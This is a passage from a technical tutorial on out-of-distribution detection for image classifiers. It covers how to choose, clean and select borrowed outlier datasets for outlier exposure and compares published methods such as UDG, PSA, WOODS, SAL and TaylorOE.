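The outliers must not show any of the classifier's own classes. Dog photographs among the outliers for CIFAR-10 would lower the classifier's confidence on dogs. Large web collections contain many such photographs, so the developer has to find and remove them before training. Outliers can still look similar to the classifier's classes. A pickup truck is a legitimate outlier for CIFAR-10, whose truck class excludes pickups, although training on it may somewhat lower the classifier's confidence on ordinary trucks.

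The outliers also have to be separate from the test images. The CIFAR-100 results of Wan and colleagues suggest that using different classes may not be enough if both sets come from the same source.

### Diversity and size

Hendrycks and colleagues compared outlier sets by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.

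Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 4% of ID inputs. Given 100 OOD and 500 ID inputs, it flags 80 OOD and 20 ID inputs, so its precision is 80%. If there are 5,000 ID inputs instead, it flags 200 of them, and its precision drops to 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues always tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

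Their CIFAR-10 classifier had these average AUPRs:

| Outliers used in training | AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.1% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten classes gave more than half of the possible gain, and using more than fifty barely helped further. The results in the middle rows may be somewhat inflated, because the usual test sets for CIFAR-10 include CIFAR-100 itself.

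Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that diversity matters as well as size. The table doesn't separate the two, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and fifty classes supply five times as many images as ten. Two other results are better evidence that diversity matters. Reducing the sample drawn from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to 50,000 images made a negligible difference. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they cover only ten classes, and using them as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline. CIFAR-10 closely resembles CIFAR-100, though, so its lack of diversity may not be the only reason it helped so little.

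Even the main experiments used only around 1% of the 80 million images, because fine-tuning was short. For a classifier of small images, 50,000 varied outliers are therefore a reasonable start. A developer with time to spare should probably add new kinds of images before more of the same kind.

### Realism and easy cues

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding noise to ID images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and didn't detect new OOD inputs any better than before. It could satisfy the outlier term by checking only for noise, so training didn't require it to learn anything else about unfamiliar images.

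A difference in resolution or file format can provide an equally easy cue. Suppose the ID images are sharp photographs 224 pixels wide, and the outliers are 32-pixel images enlarged to the same size. Only the outliers are blurry, so a network can minimise the outlier loss by giving uniform predictions whenever it detects blur. That network could still make confident predictions on a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object. It would also give uniform predictions on a blurry photograph of a familiar object, which should still count as ID.

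In-distribution (ID) images and outliers should go through the same cropping, resizing and compression. Enlarging a small image doesn't restore its detail, so if the resolutions differ, the developer should shrink the higher-resolution images to match or find another outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues switched to ImageNet-22K for their classifiers of larger images because the resolution of 80 Million Tiny Images was too low. In their text experiments, making the outliers more like the ID data improved detection significantly.

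The outliers don't have to resemble the inputs the classifier must later reject. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers. With OOD inputs as the positive class, the FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters and other characters.

A likely explanation is that ordinary training on digits only teaches the network which strokes separate a 3 from an 8, so a curved line in an emoji can count as evidence for a digit. Natural photographs are full of curves, edges and patches of colour that don't belong to digits. To give uniform predictions on these photographs, the network has to stop using such fragments as evidence unless they form a digit, so an emoji then provides little evidence for any class.

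The reverse pairing worked badly for Lee and colleagues, probably because house numbers look so different from all ten CIFAR-10 classes that the network can identify them without learning much about what makes something a dog or a truck.

Training on natural photographs also leaves some unfamiliar inputs undetected. With ImageNet-22K as the pool, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's FPR95 fell from 52.3% to 0.4% on house numbers, but only from 51.7% to 49.0% on images whose pixel values were each randomly −1 or 1. If a broken camera might send noise or blank frames, the developer should test for them separately.

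### Closeness to the ID data

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether outliers close to the ID data work better. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three outlier sets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, and near-OOD images they generated.

Their generator was a GAN, a network trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They added two terms to its loss, one rewarding visual similarity to CIFAR-100 photographs and the other rewarding disagreement among six classifiers about what the image showed. They kept only images with moderate disagreement, because very low disagreement suggested a familiar class and very high disagreement suggested an image too unlike the training data. The ImageNet version of these images consists of patches from familiar objects in an odd order.

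The table gives the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, which none of the classifiers had used as outliers:

| Outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

(The paper's discussion names CIFAR-100 as the middle set, but CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data, and the paper's table lists CIFAR-10.) Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by less than one point in every case. The generated images did best with both networks. The order of the other two sets is less certain because they differ by only 0.2 points with the second network.

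This ranking fits the idea that closer outliers are more useful, but the outliers also become more diverse down the table. House numbers show only digits, CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, and the generated images derive from all hundred CIFAR-100 classes. The comparison also lacks a broad collection of real photographs, the obvious alternative in practice.

An earlier comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues included a broad set of real outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier together with the GAN of Lee and colleagues, and the classifier's FPR95 was 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% from ordinary training. Fine-tuning the same network on real web photographs lowered the figure to 11.8%. Generated outliers can beat a narrow set of real ones, but these two experiments don't show that they beat a broad one.

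The outliers' similarity to the ID data and their diversity could both matter, because the classifier's confidence on an input after training depends on the ratio of ID density to outlier density there. Outliers that resemble the ID data lower confidence just outside the known classes, where distant outliers have little influence. A varied set lowers confidence on more kinds of unfamiliar input.

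Emphasising outliers that closely resemble the training data can weaken detection of other unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise. Combining a broad collection with some close outliers is probably safer than using either alone.

### What no pool can guarantee

Learning theory sets a limit on all of these choices. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on ID data can be sure of approaching the best possible detector as the data grow. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), states the requirement as

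$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $S$ is a set of $n$ ID training examples, $A(S)$ is the classifier the algorithm produces from them, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available classifiers. $R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every pair $D$ of ID and OOD distributions that might occur. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve this if any pair might occur.

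Part of the difficulty is that the two distributions may overlap, so the same image can be either ID or OOD. But Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that ruling out overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even if the amount of training data needed is allowed to differ from one pair of distributions to another.

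Suppose a dog classifier's training set happens to contain no huskies. Huskies may be among the dogs it should recognise, or it may be meant to handle only other breeds, which would make huskies out-of-distribution (OOD). Because the training set is the same in both cases, the detector has to treat a husky the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

A detector can be guaranteed never to accept an OOD input if ID and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. It accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest, so it rejects fewer ID inputs as training examples accumulate. This is hard to apply to pixels, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and it could take an astronomical number of examples to have one within $\tau$ of every dog photograph. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network may separate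 ID and OOD inputs in its feature space instead.

The theorems assume training without auxiliary outliers, but the limit still applies when a fixed set of images is borrowed, because the algorithm $A$ can be any procedure that turns ID data into a classifier, including one that always uses the same borrowed images. A pool helps only if it carries some information about the OOD inputs that will occur. For example, a developer who knows that users of a plant app will also photograph flowers has reason to include flowers in the pool.

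### Pools in use

Published experiments mostly rely on a few collections:

| Pool | Contents | Typical ID data |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Web images, 32×32 pixels | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
| TinyImages300k | Cleaned version of the collection above | CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 training images in 200 classes, 64×64 pixels | CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 597-class variant | Images from other ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
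| ImageNet-21K or 22K | Photographs in roughly 21,000 or 22,000 classes | Tiny ImageNet, Places365, ImageNet-1K |
| 800 classes of ImageNet-1K | Photographs from the same source as the ID data | 100 other classes of ImageNet-1K |

80 Million Tiny Images contained offensive images and labels, and its creators withdrew it in 2020, so a new project can't simply repeat the 2018 method. One replacement is TinyImages300k, which has about 300,000 images. *Outlier Exposure*, a worked example in the documentation of the pytorch-ood software library, uses it to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. After ten epochs, the AUROC on textures was 98.7%, compared with the 97.7% Hendrycks and colleagues reported with the original collection. The comparison isn't exact because the example starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet without the CIFAR-10 classes, but the smaller set appears to be enough. Its images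 still come from the withdrawn collection, and a developer who wants to avoid that can use an ImageNet-based pool.

Tiny ImageNet is easy to handle, but a classifier trained on it needs other test sets. The 597-class variant leaves out the classes in the Tiny ImageNet test images, but its images still come from the same source as the test images, which remains a problem.

ImageNet-21K and 22K offer the most variety for larger photographs, but they also contain classes from ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class training set. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded all ImageNet-1K images from their pool, which also removed the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

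The last row of the table is a useful test because ID images and outliers share a source, which leaves fewer differences in format for the network to exploit. Shen and colleagues used 100 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID data and 800 others as outliers, and compared standard outlier exposure with their subspace method, RecOE (ID inputs positive):

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
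| Outlier exposure | 69.2% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| RecOE | 63.6% | 80.8% | 78.9% |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, RecOE wrongly accepts fewer OOD images than outlier exposure does. But its AUROC is lower, which means that the OOD images it does accept tend to rank higher among the ID images. A developer who can use a stricter threshold may therefore prefer outlier exposure.

Shen and colleagues take the result as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse pool. But RecOE's FPR95 is only 5.6 points lower than outlier exposure's here, compared with 25.6 points lower when all of ImageNet-1K was the ID data and ImageNet-21K was the pool. Both the pool and the number of ID classes changed, so it isn't clear which reduced the advantage. Training the same 100-class classifier with each pool would settle this.

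### A pool for apple leaves

Many developers work with images that have no customary outlier dataset. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves to sort them into five classes, one healthy and four diseased. Shah used ImageNet-O for the outliers, a ready-made set of 2,000 photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, with 1,600 for training and 400 for validation.

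The tests used photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The AUROCs were:

| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margins | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

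Using 1,600 general photographs improved detection considerably on all three test sets, although the baseline for flowers is uncertain because Shah gives 0.415 in the results table and 0.58 in a later analysis. Apple leaves, like digits, are a narrow subject, which may be why such a small pool was enough.

Outlier exposure had a less clear advantage on flowers, the test set that looks most like the leaves. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the classifier with separate outputs, which used no outliers, and its FPR95 was worse (84.7% against 74.5%).

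Shah treats the extra outlier class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison, reasoning that it assumes labelled OOD data. But outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 images and also treated them all as OOD. The training schedule more likely explains the difference. The classifier with the extra class started again from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate.

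For most methods, cars were about as hard to reject as flowers, although a person would consider cars much less similar to leaves. A developer therefore can't judge similarity by eye alone, and can judge it better by running the existing classifier on candidate images and checking which ones receive high confidence.

The tests leave out some of the most relevant inputs. Shah expects a deployed system to receive pictures of other crops, but none of the test sets consists of other crops' leaves or of apple diseases outside the five classes. A network could do well on all three just by distinguishing orchard close-ups from other photographs. The original dataset contained rarer classes, which Shah removed to simplify the task. Some of these could have served as near-OOD outliers, and the others as a harder test.

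Outliers can also come from the inputs that a system collects in use. Shah tried WOODS, a 2022 method that learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, on about 1,500 leaves mixed with the same 1,600 outliers. It did worse than outlier exposure on all three test sets, with an AUROC of 76.2% on flowers. Separating the outliers from the familiar images before training appears to be worth the effort.

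Small datasets may also need a different training schedule. Hendrycks and colleagues got better results by training from scratch with outliers, but Shah found that this did not converge stably with about 10,000 images. Fine-tuning worked with a reduced learning rate and a warm-up period of training on classification alone. With a high learning rate and a large $\lambda$, the classifier drifted towards uniform predictions even on the leaves.

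### Checklist

Before training, check that:

- the pool contains none of the classifier's own classes;
- the test images come from other sources than the pool, not just from other classes;
- the pool covers at least several dozen kinds of image, with 50,000 images as a first target where that many are available;
- ID images and outliers have similar native resolution and go through identical processing;
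- the pool includes near misses that users are likely to submit, as well as plainly different images;
- some outliers from a separate source remain for validation;
- the collection is still available and its terms permit the intended use.

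## Removing familiar examples from the borrowed data

Borrowed outlier data can contain in-distribution images, which contaminate it, even when its class names don't match those of the training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that about 15% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet show something from a CIFAR-10 class. Tiny ImageNet has no class called "dog", for example, but six of its 200 classes are dog breeds, such as Chihuahua and golden retriever.

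How much cleaning a pool needs depends partly on the classes the classifier was trained on. Among 10,000 scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, Yang and colleagues counted 2 that show CIFAR-10 classes and 2,429 that show CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-100 probably has more matches because it includes furniture and buildings.

### The cap on confidence

Suppose a fraction $e$ of the outlier set really comes from the ID distribution, with the classes in their usual proportions. For an ID input that resembles none of the true outliers, the outlier density is then $e\,p_{in}(x)$. With this density, the optimal prediction under outlier exposure gives an image whose class is beyond doubt a top probability of

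$$\frac{1 + \lambda e / K}{1 + \lambda e}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten classes, the cap is about 0.96 for $e = 0.1$ and 0.82 for $e = 0.5$. These values were calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment.

Contamination does more harm when it is concentrated in a few classes. Dog breeds make up 3% of Tiny ImageNet, and dogs make up 10% of CIFAR-10, so dogs are 0.3 times as common in the pool as in the ID data. Substituting 0.3 for $e$ gives a cap of 0.88 for dogs, while classes absent from the pool have no cap.

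In theory, evenly spread contamination lowers confidence but doesn't change the most probable class, because the uniform target adds the same amount to every class. An ideal classifier would also rank unambiguous inputs in the same order, because its confidence would still fall as true outliers become more common relative to in-distribution data.

Real classifiers come close to this at low contamination. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, mixed CIFAR images into a pool of web photographs and measured the average FPR95 over six test sets, with the energy score (ID inputs positive):

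| Share of ID images in the pool | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 50.5% |
| 25% | 5.2% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 57.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 82.3% |
| No outlier training | 33.4% | 74.7% |

Classifiers trained with a pool containing 10% in-distribution (ID) images detected outliers almost as well as those trained with a clean pool. At 90%, outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 did worse than training without outliers. The ID images replaced true outliers in each batch, so the lower rows of the table reflect both more wrong examples and fewer right ones.

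Accuracy can also fall, although the ideal formula doesn't predict it. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) kept the labelled data fixed and varied only the contamination. Their CIFAR-100 classifier was 75.0% accurate with a clean pool and 73.0% accurate when half the pool was ID.

A developer who only needs to filter inputs can tolerate a few per cent of familiar examples in the borrowed data, but one who uses the classifier's probabilities should remove them more thoroughly.

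### Cleaning the pool

Duplicates are a good place to start, because removing them requires no judgement about classes. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the larger collection originally contained the photographs used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. Comparing checksums of the decoded pixels finds exact copies. Comparing the features that a pretrained network computes for each image, then inspecting the closest pairs, can find cropped, resized or compressed copies. Neither check finds new photographs of classes the classifier was trained on, such as dogs.

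If the pool has labels, researchers can remove the classes that overlap with the classifier's. Searching the class names for "dog" misses "Chihuahua" and wrongly removes "hot dog". ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a dictionary database that records which things are kinds of other things, so a program can remove every class that is a kind of dog. This method can remove too much. For example, WordNet lists pickups as a kind of truck, but they are legitimate outliers for CIFAR-10.

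Yang and colleagues list the Tiny ImageNet classes that match cats and dogs, but the WordNet identifiers they give are wrong. The one beside "Persian cat", n04146614, is the identifier for "school bus". Anyone reusing the list should look up the classes by name.

Labels describe only part of a photograph. Yang and colleagues found many images in unrelated classes that also showed a CIFAR-10 object, and had to remove them by hand. The labels in Places365 name scenes, but 1,305 of the dataset's 36,500 test images showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes.

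To help find these images, researchers can train the classifier on the ID data alone, run it on the pool and sort the images by confidence within each predicted class. A model trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, can provide a second check. It can compare each image with "a photo of a dog" and with captions for other things, and it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier. Both methods can miss a small dog in the background, and a caption model may not separate trucks from pickups the way the dataset's creators did.

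Deleting every image that the classifier is confident about would be a mistake, because some of them are useful outliers. The classifier may give a wolf a 99% probability of being a dog, and nobody can tell the wolf from a real dog by that number alone. The wolf is especially useful because the classifier is so wrong about it. Its gradient on the top logit is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, compared with 0.05 for an image whose top probability is already 15%. High-confidence images should therefore be inspected before any are removed.

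The last step is to inspect a sample by hand. If 300 randomly chosen images contain no ID examples, the contamination is probably below 1%, since a pool with 1% would pass this check only about 5% of the time. That is low if the remaining examples are spread over all ten classes. But if they are all dogs, the cap for dogs is still 0.96, so it also helps to check the few dozen images with the highest confidence for each class. A person can miss ID examples too, especially when the images are 32 pixels wide or the classes require expert knowledge.

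### Sorting the pool during training

Large pools may still contain ID images after all these steps. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a method that works with a contaminated pool, and a benchmark to test it. The benchmark, SC-OOD (semantically coherent OOD detection), labels test images by what they show, so a Chihuahua from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The training pool is Tiny ImageNet with its dogs and cats left in.

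Their method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), sorts the pool again in every epoch:

1. It computes features for all the labelled and unlabelled images and divides them into 1,000 clusters.
2. If labelled images of one class make up more than 80% of a cluster, the unlabelled images in that cluster receive the same label and join the ID training data.
3. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers.

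From the second epoch on, the labels from the previous round also count towards the 80%. The network has an additional task, predicting each image's cluster, which is meant to improve its features. The results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six test sets and scored by MSP, were (ID inputs positive):

| Training | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the pool | 58.3% | 94.9% |
| Outlier exposure on the whole pool | 50.5% | 91.9% |
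| Outlier exposure with cluster filtering | 40.9% | 92.3% |
| Full UDG | 36.2% | 92.9% |

Filtering clearly improved detection but recovered little of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to ID images in the pool. If they are right, the filter must have missed many of those images. This could happen if photographs from the two sources look so different that ImageNet dogs form their own cluster. That cluster would contain few labelled images, so all its dogs would still be treated as outliers.

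In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found further signs that UDG's selection is noisy. When they retrained a network on UDG's final selection, the FPR95 rose from 36.2% to 44.4%. Their method, PSA, adds a third group for uncertain images and leaves it out of training.

PSA first trains the network for 30 epochs on labelled data and uses the energies of the labelled images to set two thresholds. For CIFAR-10, pool images that look more familiar than 90% of the labelled images join the ID data under their predicted class, and those that look less familiar than 70% of the labelled images become outliers. PSA repeats this sorting every epoch, then retrains the network on the final selection. An extra loss pulls the features of each class together and treats all outliers as one more class.

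On the same CIFAR-10 benchmark, PSA had an FPR95 of 13.1% and an accuracy of 94.5%. Comparing this with UDG's FPR95 of 36.2% overstates PSA's advantage. Peng and colleagues trained for twice as many epochs as Yang and colleagues, and got a lower FPR95 even with an ordinary classifier (46.0% against 58.3%). A fairer test is to remove the discard group from PSA, which raised its FPR95 to 20.5%.

PSA also provides evidence about overly strict filtering. Peng and colleagues varied the outlier threshold and kept the other one fixed:

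| Labelled images below the outlier threshold | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 34.9% |
| 5% | 19.3% |
| 10% | 13.7% |
| 30% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 14.2% |

In the top row, the outliers are only those images that look less familiar than every labelled photograph, and detection was slightly worse than after ordinary training. A looser threshold lets in some ID images but also keeps the outliers that resemble them, and here it gave clearly better detection than the strict one. The strict threshold also leaves fewer outliers, which may explain part of the difference. A comparison with random subsets of equal size would separate the two effects.

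### Learning from deployment data

A deployed system collects unlabelled inputs as it runs, and these may match future OOD inputs better than any borrowed dataset. But most of the collected inputs are usually ID, so outlier exposure can't use them directly.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS for this case. It trains a detector to accept as few of the collected images as possible, under two constraints. The detector must still accept about 95% of the labelled ID images, and the classification loss must stay below a limit. The reasoning is simple if $e$ is again the ID share of the collection:

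$$\text{share accepted} = e \times \text{ID accepted} + (1-e) \times \text{OOD accepted}$$

The first constraint keeps the ID part high, so the detector can lower the total substantially only by rejecting OOD images. This works without knowing $e$ or labeling the collection. In practice, the program adds a penalty for each constraint and increases that penalty's weight whenever the network violates the constraint by more than a small tolerance.

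Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained on 25,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and used the other 25,000 to make collections that were 90% ID. When the outliers in the collection came from the same dataset as the test outliers, the average FPR95 (with ID inputs as positives) was 11.5% for WOODS and 18.9% for outlier exposure. When the training outliers were web photographs instead, the averages on the same five test sets were 54.3% and 73.6%. The low figures therefore apply only if future OOD inputs resemble those already collected.

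Cleaning is still worthwhile where it's possible. With no contamination, outlier exposure averaged 45.0% on those five sets, slightly better than WOODS with the same clean pool (46.6%) and clearly better than WOODS with the mixed pool. In Shah's apple-leaf experiment, WOODS on a mixture also did worse than outlier exposure on separated outliers.

SAL (Separate And Learn) tries to extract the outliers before training on them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start with a classifier trained on labelled ID data. For each collected image they treat the predicted class as correct and compute the gradient, the change in the weights that training on the image would cause. They subtract the average ID gradient and find the direction $v$ along which the results are largest overall. The filtering score is

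$$\tau_i = \langle \nabla_i - \bar{\nabla}_{in},\, v \rangle^2$$

Images that score above a threshold become candidate outliers, and a binary detector learns to separate them from the labelled images. The threshold can be set so that about 95% of in-distribution images fall below it.

On CIFAR-100, SAL reached an average FPR95 of 1.9% when the collection was 90% ID and the training outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. Du and colleagues list WOODS at 7.8%, the figure for a variant with a separate detection network. With textures as the outliers, SAL's filter missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images. At those rates, for every 100 images in a collection that is 90% ID, the filter would select about 3.3 ID images and 7 outliers. About a third of the candidates would therefore be ID, compared with 90% before filtering.

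SAL probably also misses the outliers that the classifier is most confident about. If the predicted class already has a probability near 1, treating it as correct produces almost no gradient, so the filter marks the image as familiar.

A successor, *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025), replaces the largest direction with a median, which a few extreme images can't easily distort. It repeatedly removes the images whose absence brings the collection's median gradient closest to the average ID gradient. Its average FPR95 was lower than that of WOODS by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10.

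The theory behind Medix limits the share of ID images wrongly removed to about $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of true outliers in the collection, plus a term that shrinks as the collection grows. The first term is 11% at $\pi = 0.1$ but 100% at $\pi = 0.5$, so the limit is useful for deployment data that are mostly ID but guarantees nothing for a typical borrowed pool, which is mostly OOD. It also applies to an exact search, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

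### Weakening the outlier loss

Another approach leaves the pool as it is and reduces the influence of images that look like ID data. TaylorOE, the method of Fukuda and Aizawa, starts from the series

$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

The outlier loss averages $-\log p$ over the classes, so probabilities near zero make it very large. TaylorOE keeps only the first $t$ terms, so the loss stays bounded. (The paper prints $n!$ where the series has $n$. With factorials, all orders above about ten would give practically the same loss, but the reported results differ between orders 20 and 30.)

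The truncation multiplies the upward pull on each class by $1 - (1-p_k)^t$, which is close to zero when $p_k$ is much smaller than $1/t$. Take a ten-class classifier and $t = 20$:

| Top probability | Each other class | Gradient on top logit, outlier exposure | Same, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9991 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

TaylorOE almost ignores images that the classifier is confident about, but still learns from those it is uncertain about. When 90% of the pool was in-distribution, TaylorOE lowered the average FPR95 from 16.8% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.0% to 50.9% on CIFAR-100. In the same experiment, WOODS reached 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on CIFAR-100.

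Resistance to contamination can't be the whole explanation, because TaylorOE also beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 when the pool was clean (41.5% versus 50.1%). The method needs tuning, since the best order on CIFAR-10 was 20 with 90% contamination and 30 with 50%, while on CIFAR-100 it was about 300. And it can't distinguish a real dog from a wolf that the classifier confidently labels a dog. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect that it weakens learning from difficult outliers, because combining it with a method that generates such outliers gave no consistent benefit.

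*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to give each image a weight, high for probable outliers and low for probable ID images, and updates the weights during training. Lan and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods on real and simulated data. Weighting could help by raising the cap. If the ID images in a pool with $e = 0.1$ received a weight of 0.2 and the true outliers kept a weight of 1, the cap would rise from 0.96 to 0.99. An outlier mistaken for an ID image would still have some influence, whereas a filter would remove it.

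### Recognising contamination after training

A fall in ID accuracy is the easiest symptom of contamination to notice, but a large $\lambda$ or a high learning rate can also cause it. Comparing the average confidence for each class on held-out ID images before and after outlier training helps narrow down the cause. Settings that are too aggressive should affect most classes, while contamination often affects a few. If confidence has dropped mainly on dogs and cats, it makes sense to search the pool for animals. Classes that resemble legitimate outliers can also lose confidence, as trucks may after training on pickups, so the images need to be checked before any are removed.

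It is better to search the pool for in-distribution (ID) images with the classifier from before outlier training. Fukuda and Aizawa found that after outlier exposure on a pool with 90% ID images, the outlier loss was low on both ID images and true outliers, so the trained network no longer helps to tell them apart.

If dogs remain among the borrowed outliers, a network can learn to recognise the source of a photograph and give low confidence only to dogs that look like the borrowed ones. Its accuracy and confidence on held-out CIFAR dogs would then stay high, while it rejects dogs photographed with another camera. Held-out images from the original dataset may therefore not reveal the problem. A few dozen photographs of each known class from a third source are enough for a first check.

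## Selecting which outliers to train on

Most images in even a clean pool of outliers are easy, and the classifier soon learns little from them. Under outlier exposure, the gradient on the top logit is that class's probability minus $1/K$. Suppose that, after some fine-tuning, a ten-class classifier gives 950 of 1,000 outliers a top probability of 0.12 and the other 50 a top probability of 0.90. The gradient is 0.02 for each easy image and 0.80 for each hard one. These sum to 19 for the easy images and 40 for the hard ones, so 5% of the pool contributes about two thirds of the total gradient. A random batch of 128 outliers contains only about six hard ones.

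The other losses behave similarly. With a reject class, the gradient on the reject logit is the reject probability minus one, which is only −0.01 once that probability reaches 99%. With energy margins, the gradient is zero for any outlier whose energy is above $m_{out}$.

Selection methods use the current network to score many candidate outliers and train on only some of them. Easy images, on which the classifier already has low confidence, are still useful. If its confidence on one of them rises again, that image's gradient grows and training corrects the mistake, but only if the selection rule doesn't always leave the image out.

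### Eight candidates

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class has scored eight outliers, and there is room to train on two. The numbers are invented:

| Image | Feature cluster | Reject probability | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Animals | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Fox | Animals | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Tractor | Objects | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Bear | Animals | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Bulldozer | Objects | 0.55 | 0.45 |
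| Lizard | Animals | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Lamp | Objects | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Bridge | Objects | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Random selection picks any of the 28 possible pairs with equal probability, and 15 of them contain neither the wolf nor the fox. Its average gradient per image is 0.46. Hardest-first selection picks the wolf and the fox, with an average of 0.925, but both are animals that look like dogs. Cluster-wise selection picks the hardest image from each cluster, the wolf and the tractor. Their average is 0.825, about a tenth lower than with hardest-first selection, but they cover both kinds of image.

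If the "wolf" is really a husky with the wrong label, hardest-first and cluster-wise selection both train the classifier to reject a dog.

### Learning a weight for each outlier

Background resampling, which Li and Vasconcelos proposed in 2020, learns how much each outlier should count. Salehi and colleagues describe it as a way of choosing a suitable number of outliers from a large dataset so that those near the boundary between ID and OOD have more influence. The outlier term in the loss becomes

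$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathrm{outliers}}\big[w(x')\, H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big]$$

where $w(x')$ is the weight of the outlier $x'$.

In the formula for the optimal classifier, the weights multiply the outlier density, so the probability that an input is ID becomes $r(x) = p_{in}(x) / (p_{in}(x) + \lambda\, w(x)\, p_{out}(x))$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, an unambiguous image that is equally common in both datasets has an optimal top probability of 0.70 at a weight of 1, 0.40 at a weight of 4 and 1.00 at a weight of 0. Leaving an image out is the same as giving it a weight of 0, so every selection rule changes the outlier distribution that the classifier learns from.

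### Taking a slice of the ranking: NTOM and ATOM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, rank the candidates by reject probability and train on one slice of the ranking. Each epoch has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ candidates at random from the pool (400,000 in the CIFAR experiments).
2. Compute their reject probabilities with the current network.
3. Sort them from the lowest probability (hardest) to the highest.
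4. Skip the first $qN$ and keep the next $n$ (100,000).
5. Train for one epoch on the ID data and the selected outliers.

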